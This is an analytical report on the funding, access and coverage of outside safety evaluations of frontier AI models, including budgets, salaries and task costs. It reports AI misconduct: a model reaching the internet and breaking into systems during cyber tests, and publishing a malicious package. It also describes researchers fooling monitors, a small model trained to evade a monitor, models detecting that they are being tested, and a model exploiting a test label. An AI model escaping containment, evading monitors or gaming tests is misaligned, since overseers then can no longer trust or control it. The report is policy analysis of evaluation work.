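On 23 July 2026, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests in Irregular's environments. Anthropic later specified that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models and "briefly" paused its own. It announced on 31 August that outside tests had resumed. Reuters reported that they had stopped for "several weeks".

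Anthropic named only one affected evaluator, Irregular. The pause applied to cyber tests, and there is no sign that it stopped METR's work on other risks. Anthropic also did not describe any ban on testing public versions of Claude, so the pause removed only the access that an evaluator can't buy elsewhere.

Anthropic had good reason to act because its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. But the decision also showed how quickly a developer can end outside testing. Anthropic decided when to stop, when to resume and on what terms. It paused its own tests only briefly, which suggests that it could test its unreleased models for cyber risks while outsiders still couldn't.

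It now asks every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to normally run tests without internet access, verify the isolation each time, and have the model itself look for ways out before the main test begins. Evaluators should also monitor the model continuously and stop it if it leaves the permitted area. These precautions are sensible, but they add to the staff and infrastructure costs that free tokens don't cover.

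Anthropic wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and network connections are allowed, and this practice could affect what evaluators find. UK AISI's most worrying result on OpenAI's Astra came from simulated tests in which the rules didn't mention the internet. An evaluator that strictly followed Anthropic's practice could run only the version with explicit rules, which gave far more reassuring results. Anthropic could avoid this by exempting tests in which every target, including the apparent internet, is simulated.

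### Whether public institutes are less exposed

Public institutes have more bargaining power than METR and SecureBio and have received unusually deep access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with documented weaknesses and details of how the safeguards worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the institutes with improving the company's security and encourages other developers to work with them.

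But outside the EU, an institute that wants to test an unreleased model still has to ask the developer for access. Anthropic kept its latest Claude model from UK AISI after the institute reported, on 4 August, the accident in its own cyber tests. The accident gave Anthropic a security reason to be cautious, so the refusal doesn't prove retaliation. Even so, officials may wonder whether they will lose access if they report another problem.

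Smaller institutes can also depend on larger ones. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models, though they don't conclude that it couldn't have. In the three published joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. A government that contributes only tasks has to rely on another country's institute for the results and on the developer for the model.

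The EU AI Office has a stronger legal position because it can fine a developer that refuses access. But a legal right to access a model doesn't provide the staff to design good tests for it, and Adan and colleagues use the Office as their example of an institute that, in the joint exercises, ran tests others had designed.

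## Which models and risks are tested under each source of money

An outsider can test a model only if somebody pays for the work and the outsider has access to the model. These conditions favour a few models and risks.

Outside testing of the developers' flagship models is uneven. OpenAI names five outside organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and mentions four more red-teaming firms without naming them. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and so did a group called Neo Research, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. It is often unclear which version of a Google, Meta or xAI model an outsider tested, so the table gives known outside work on any of their recent models.

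| Developer and model | Outside tester and timing | Risks | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, before release | Attacks on forbidden targets, sabotage of safety research, ability to evade monitoring | British taxpayers |
| | Apollo Research, before release | Deception and sabotage | Undisclosed; Apollo generally charges a fee |
| | SecureBio, before release | Dangerous biology, and safeguards against it | Not stated by OpenAI |
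| | Irregular, before release | Cyberattacks | Undisclosed; probably OpenAI |
| | Gray Swan and four unnamed firms, before release | Attacks on the model and its safeguards | Undisclosed; probably OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, before release | Probably autonomous abilities and loss of control, METR's usual subjects | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Google and Meta, most capable internal models | METR, February to March 2026 | AI agents running without permission | METR's donors |
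| Google and Meta, versions unclear | Irregular, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Undisclosed; probably the developers |
| xAI, versions unclear | Epoch AI, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | CAISI, after release | General capabilities | US taxpayers |
| | Neo Research, after release | Whether the model recognises tests | Unclear |

A short entry doesn't prove that a developer avoids outside testing. Google, Meta and xAI may use evaluators they don't name, as OpenAI does, but the public can't judge the work of unnamed evaluators.

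METR's coverage varies widely between developers even when fees play no part. Its updates for January to early November 2026 include eight examinations, each covering one developer's model, monitoring system or risk report. Six concern Anthropic, two concern OpenAI, and none concerns Google, Meta or xAI, although METR's separate Frontier Risk Report covered Google and Meta. METR published a summary of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but it lists no test of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. Coverage most likely depends on which invitations METR receives from developers and on its limited time.

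OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the company's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A few months earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below that threshold and reported no outside test of the risk, so readers had only OpenAI's own tests for judging how close its models were to the threshold.

### How each payer chooses risks

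Developers pay mainly for tests that their own policies call for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model's rating in each area determines which safeguards OpenAI must have before releasing it, so the company has a reason to pay for evidence in those areas.

OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity tests produced more alarming results than its outside tester's did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and let it work for long periods without guidance. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a build of a widely used browser that lacked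 some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The results don't conflict, because the targets differed, but someone who had seen only Irregular's findings might have doubted that Astra deserved a "Critical" rating.

Laws also affect what developers test and publish. China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess what a frontier model could do if misused. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch.

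The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are. They may have tested models privately, and the figure counts every release since 2021, giving a minor model as much weight as a flagship. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which is more informative than the 3.6% figure. OpenAI published tests in all three areas for Astra.

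Governments also have different priorities, so public money doesn't always go to national security. CAISI leans most towards national security, and NIST wants to hire specialists in offensive hacking to work there. In China, the authorities are building a safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The EU's testing tender sets aside about 13% of its money for wider social risks such as discrimination.

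UK AISI studied risks in Astra that few customers would think of. It measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that needs less written reasoning leaves less for monitoring systems to read. UK AISI warned that its estimate for Astra could be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

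AI self-improvement has received more outside attention at Anthropic than at OpenAI because donors are concerned about catastrophes. In May and again in November, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and did not run a full set of tests, but this was still more outside scrutiny than OpenAI reported for Astra.

University researchers mostly study models they can download or use for a fee. They are also the most likely to examine social impacts, because that work rarely requires an unreleased model and counts as research in several academic fields.

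### Social impacts

Less money goes to evaluating discrimination, environmental damage and the treatment of workers than to evaluating bioweapons or hacking risks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped the gaps in developers' and outsiders' evaluations of these social harms. The study was a project of the EvalEval Coalition, which also produced the analysis of rising evaluation costs.

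OpenAI's card for Astra shows how both groups can leave out some issues. OpenAI tested the model's health advice, factual accuracy, responses to users in distress and treatment of users under 18. The outside tests in the card all concern security, dangerous biology or misbehaviour by the model. None of the card's main sections deals with discrimination, the electricity used in training, or the pay of people who prepared the data.

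More money would close some of these gaps but not others. With a grant for tokens and staff, a researcher could test for discrimination by sending the public version of a model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But the researcher still could not calculate the energy used to train Astra or find out what data workers earned, because OpenAI and its suppliers hold the records. A law could require developers to publish these figures, which would cost taxpayers much less than trying to estimate them from outside.

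### Testing Chinese models without permission

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's agreement, because the weights were public. It could take as long as it liked and publish the result without showing the company a draft. Others can repeat the test if CAISI shares its questions.

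Open-weight models can still be hard to test. Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, can detect evaluations. This could mislead CAISI as easily as it could a contracted evaluator, although researchers can at least examine an open-weight model's internal calculations.

CAISI could be accused of choosing which models to test for political reasons. Its report on DeepSeek compares the best American and Chinese models over time, which shows which country is ahead. A finding that a Chinese model is eight months behind also serves NIST's stated aim of spreading American AI abroad.

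There are also good safety reasons to test DeepSeek. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it after release. Chinese developers publish few safety results, so an outside test adds more to public knowledge than another test of a well-documented American model would. If the lag stayed at eight months and applied equally to hacking, a free model with Astra's abilities could appear around May 2027. Governments would want to know that whichever country the model came from.

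The need for consent also biases the public record, even if CAISI is neutral. An American developer can limit CAISI's access to an unreleased model and negotiate over what CAISI publishes, but DeepSeek can't do either for a model that anyone can download. CAISI could therefore find equally serious problems in both countries' models and publish more about the Chinese ones.

CAISI could answer the charge by choosing which models to test according to a public rule. Critics now have to guess why it tested one model and not another. CAISI might test every model, American or foreign, that scores above a certain level on a public benchmark, and report the same kinds of results for each. If an American developer refused access or permission to publish, CAISI could say so.

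### Models that only company staff can use

When a developer keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders can't download or buy it and can access it only by invitation. Customers have no reason to pay for tests of a model they can't buy. METR has received the widest invitation so far, on terms that left the companies considerable control over what it could disclose.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the models with benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, and asked the companies how their staff used AI agents. When progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

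METR also examined the systems meant to catch a misbehaving agent. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR lists no equivalent work at Google, Meta or xAI.

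METR thinks regular assessments of a whole company are a much better way to study misalignment than tests of one model at its public release. Astra supports this view, because OpenAI's staff used the model before the public did, and outside testing that starts just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during internal use.

Such assessments have no obvious funder other than donors. Developers could afford them but would have little commercial reason to pay for finding problems that their customers can't see and their competitors don't have to reveal. A public institute could do the work if a law gave it access to internal models, but the EU's rules may not provide that access because they exclude research models.

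### Money, access, expertise or a lack of agreed tests

Access is the main obstacle to testing closed models, even for evaluators with plenty of money. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after changing the model's cyber safeguards to fix a problem. It cited outside red-teaming as evidence that the final version blocked every severe attack it had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not test that version well enough "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". UK AISI had the staff and budget to do so. The public had to rely on OpenAI's account of work by testers OpenAI had recruited.

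Smaller limits on access, which an evaluator can't remove by raising more money, also affected the tests of Astra. When Apollo measured how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, Apollo compared it with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found that OpenAI's interface for users often didn't supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

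Funding matters more for models that anyone can download. Tokens for some Chinese models are cheap, but someone still has to pay the evaluator's staff. An evaluator without a client, government contract or interested donor probably won't test these models, even though nothing prevents it from doing so. The same is true of testing public versions of closed models for discrimination.

A shortage of expertise is hard to separate from these causes. For one of its new biology tests, OpenAI used an academic's unpublished measurements of how three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells. Few evaluators know enough virology to design such a test, and fewer can get the data. Two of OpenAI's five tests of AI self-improvement depend on its own research experiments or hardware, so an outside expert would need both the right skills and an invitation from OpenAI to run them.

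Tests built by experts can still fail. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, Astra had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true", and it is retiring the test. A harder problem to fix is that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, showed in about half of Apollo's samples that it knew it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

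Evaluators and developers also report the same tests differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a list of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any single test. Without basic details about a test, readers can't tell whether another company's model did better or merely faced easier conditions.

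Astra refused to answer some of SecureBio's virology questions. Its score depends on how those refusals are counted, and each line of the table gives the score under a different method.

| Who ran the test | Treatment of refusals | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Counted as wrong | 55.8% |
| OpenAI | Counted as right | 63.1% |
| SecureBio | Left out | 57.8% |

SecureBio may have tested a slightly different version of the model, but the gap between OpenAI's two scores comes entirely from the refusals. The gap makes no practical difference here, because all three scores are far above OpenAI's danger threshold of 31%. On another biology test, with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure and treated the model as having exceeded the threshold. A developer that counted refusals as wrong could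 have reported the same answers as below the threshold.

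## Can public and charitable money keep pace with frontier development?

The main public and charitable budgets for outside testing add up to about $118 million a year. The table converts pounds at $1.33 and euros at $1.15. Its last column lists money that covers several years or has no stated period. Some of that money also appears in the yearly figures, so the last column has no total.

| Organisation or fund | Yearly amount | Longer commitments |
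| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | $80m, budget for 2026/27 | $320m for 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| CAISI | $10m, appropriation for fiscal 2026 | None |
| EU AI Office | $3.5m, outside testing contracts only | $10.4m, assuming all the contracts run for three years |
| METR | $15m, the amount it told donors it could use in 2026 | $71m promised in the six months to August 2026; about $17m through the Audacious Project in 2024 |
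| Epoch AI | $6.2m, average of listed grants from June 2022 to September 2026 | $22.7m granted in October 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.3m, average since October 2023 | More than $10m in total |
| Total | $118m | |

Only part of the $118 million pays for tests. UK AISI also does research and makes grants, the AI Safety Fund pays for research projects, and Epoch spends much of its time tracking the industry. But the table leaves out the EU AI Office's own staff, the smaller national institutes, and nonprofits such as SecureBio and Redwood Research.

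Donors also pay for some of the work that public bodies use. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' gifts, is paying FAR.AI to develop tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office. It also gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force doing similar work for the Office.

### Developers' spending and the number of tests needed

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. At that rate, they would spend $118 million in about an hour and a half. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that much in about two days, and one with $70 billion in about 15 hours. The gap is widening. The four companies' planned spending rose 77% in a year, while DSIT cut UK AISI's allocation by 9%.

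These comparisons suggest that developers have more bargaining power than evaluators. A developer can outbid an institute for a good tester, build its own version of any test, and give away tokens at negligible cost to itself. It can also wait if it dislikes an evaluator's terms.

These comparisons are much less useful for judging how much testing the world needs. A company that doubles its data centres doesn't double the number of dangerous things its models can do. And if the four companies halved their spending next year, outside testing would look twice as well funded by comparison, even if nobody ran more tests.

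Counting the tests is a better way to judge whether funding is adequate. Suppose five developers each release three important models a year, and outsiders test each model for four risks. Those 60 tests would cost $41 million at the worked budget's $690,000 each, or $113 million with the higher token cap. They would occupy about 63 people full-time, and nonprofits and public institutes already employ a few hundred specialists. On these invented numbers, present funding is roughly the right size, but it would leave almost nothing for research if tests needed the higher cap.

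The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the government's AI Action Plan asks of it on AI readiness. That is three times the $28 million that Gates and Szakal give as NIST's target for 2027. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million, which is higher than either Congress's figure or NIST's. The $84 million estimate covers more than testing, so it doesn't contradict the calculation above.

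### Pay for technical staff

METR has told potential donors that growing its team is the main constraint on its work, and that it competes directly with developers for staff. Published salaries show how expensive that competition has become. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* offers equity on top of the salary, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* has the highest maximum salary of the jobs compared here. The nonprofit salary comes from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The public-sector salaries come from NIST (2025), UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* and a Joint Research Centre advert for a post on the same European Commission grade as the AI Office's technology specialists.

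| Employer | Role | Yearly pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Red-team engineer | $320,000 to $850,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | $380,000 to $500,000, plus equity |
| METR | Evaluation staff | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| CAISI | AI research scientist | $121,000 to $195,000 |
| UK AISI | Research scientists and engineers | $86,000 to $193,000 (£65,000 to £145,000) |
| EU AI Office | Technology specialist | $61,000 to $89,000 basic pay (€53,000 to €77,000) |

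METR's lowest salary is almost 50% higher than CAISI's highest, and OpenAI's lowest is nearly twice CAISI's highest. The jobs aren't identical, though, and San Francisco is more expensive to live in than many places.

METR has chosen to pay market rates, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Its job adverts mostly support this, though as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. In March 2026, *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000. A later advert for what appears to be the same job, *Member of Technical Staff*, offered $286,000 to $503,000, an increase of 14% at the bottom of the range and 12% at the top.

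The salaries developers pay are rising too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported a range of $295,000 to $445,000 for an OpenAI researcher working on the risks of self-improving AI. A later OpenAI advert for what seems to be the same role starts at $380,000, 29% more than the bottom of the earlier range.

Donors have let METR keep up so far. METR credits their support and strong interest from candidates for its recent hiring of researchers and an experienced chief operating officer (METR's June progress report). But hiring is expensive. METR lists about two dozen technical staff besides its leadership. If each earned the midpoint of the evaluation salary band, their salaries would total well over $9 million a year, more than METR's total spending in 2024.

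Britain partly gets around civil service pay by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary at UK AISI. The allowance makes up nearly half of the institute's top package, and the institute also pays a pension contribution worth 29% of the base salary. The top package is still £145,000, the same as in an earlier advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. Since that advert, the base salary has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

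The EU's offer looks the weakest. Besides the low basic pay, the EU AI Office (2026) gives contract staff an initial one-year contract and can employ them for at most six years, so an evaluator might have to leave just after learning how to test frontier models.

Low pay lets a public institute hire more people on the same budget, if good people accept the job. The six testers in the worked budget would cost $178,000 at UK AISI's top rate, instead of the $288,000 budgeted. UK AISI tries to attract good people with early access to models, "ample compute" and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. That probably works on people who care about public service, but they may leave when they need to buy a house in London.

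### Longer tasks

Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests. In November 2025, METR reported that most tasks behind its original estimates of models' abilities took human contractors eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. By June 2026, agents could finish tasks that would take people weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark built by METR and Epoch in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing the source code.

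METR's August job advert describes its main set of tasks as close to saturation, the point at which models pass so many tasks that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. METR expects to run the replacement on models over the following 6 to 18 months. More money can't shorten that wait by much, because people still have to write the tasks and try them out.

As tasks get longer, the cost of human comparisons rises first. The example budget pays for 480 hours of expert time, enough for 60 attempts at an eight-hour task. The same money would cover only two attempts at a 200-hour task, a length METR has already begun studying through simulation. Sixty attempts at that length would cost $1.8 million.

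Token use may grow faster than task length. UK AISI estimated that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At one billion tokens per attempt, the token bill in the worked budget would rise from $132,000 to $2.64 million. With 200-hour human comparisons as well, the whole test would cost about $4.9 million, seven times the original cost. The $118 million would then pay for 24 tests a year instead of 171.

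An evaluator could avoid part of the increase. Running 20 long tasks instead of 150 would cut the token bill to about $350,000 but make the result less certain. The evaluator could also estimate how long a task takes a person instead of paying someone to do it, though such estimates can be badly wrong.

### Can cheaper testing offset the growth?

Optimists expect evaluators to get much more out of each dollar. If thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, as Ben Cottier guesses, UK AISI alone could afford it many times over. METR is working on making tests faster and more informative. It also gives away Hawk, its software for running tests at large scale, so public institutes that use it don't have to pay engineers to write their own.

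Automating the reading of transcripts could save the most labour. METR has tested whether one model can spot another doing something it shouldn't, and hopes to learn how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, the monitoring model can safely be. Some long tasks also take little labour to grade. METR lists recreating software as work where progress is easy to check, so grading a month-long MirrorCode task need not take a person a month.

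In METR's own experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o after training against it. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o is about 25 times as large. So an evaluator that relied on cheap automatic monitors would still need skilled people to check a sample of transcripts by hand.

Cheaper tokens help less than one might expect, because prices can fall sharply for older or smaller models, but an evaluator has to test the newest one at whatever its developer charges, unless the developer waives the bill. Using more tokens would also offset the savings. An increase from 50 million to 1 billion tokens per attempt would cancel out a 95% price cut.

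Larger donations, such as this year's commitments to METR and Epoch AI, are the best evidence that public and charitable money can keep pace with frontier development. One of Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch was for computing, so at least one big donor may be willing to pay for model use directly.

Some of the organisations doing the testing are pessimistic. METR says in its August recruitment advert that evaluators don't yet run its kind of test with the scale, reliability and speed that regulation would require. Recruiting gave METR a reason to stress the work still to do, but also a reason to make its existing work sound good. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written for the network of public institutes, says that evaluators have limited money, people and time. The institutes haven't agreed on what to test first.

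Evaluation costs also rise with the number of models. Between September and November 2025, METR reported capability evaluations of five models: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.1, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. At $690,000 each, a year of evaluations at that pace would cost $13.8 million, almost all of the $15 million METR wanted for 2026. METR's evaluations probably cost less than that because it reused many tasks, but models are now making those tasks obsolete.

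METR can probably keep pace for the next few years if its donors pay what they have promised. Public institutes look more vulnerable. UK AISI's budget is flat in cash terms until 2029/30, so it would need large savings to run the same number of longer tests. CAISI could grow quickly if Congress approved the increase, but even $28 million would pay for fewer than six tests at $4.9 million each.

### What nobody outside the developers can calculate

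Developers publish neither their total spending on evaluation nor the value of the credits they give away, so outsiders cannot tell whether in-house testing is growing as fast as capital spending, or how the $118 million compares with developers' own spending on testing. The $118 million could be several times smaller or, less plausibly, about the same.

Without knowing what the credits are worth, readers also can't tell how much outside evaluators depend on developers. If METR spent $15 million on tests like the one in the worked budget, and developers supplied all the tokens, it could run about 27 tests. The tokens would be worth $3.5 million at the lower cap and $35 million at the higher one, so developers could be providing from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the resources. METR could narrow that range by publishing how many free tokens it used each year, since anyone can look up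 the list prices of public models.
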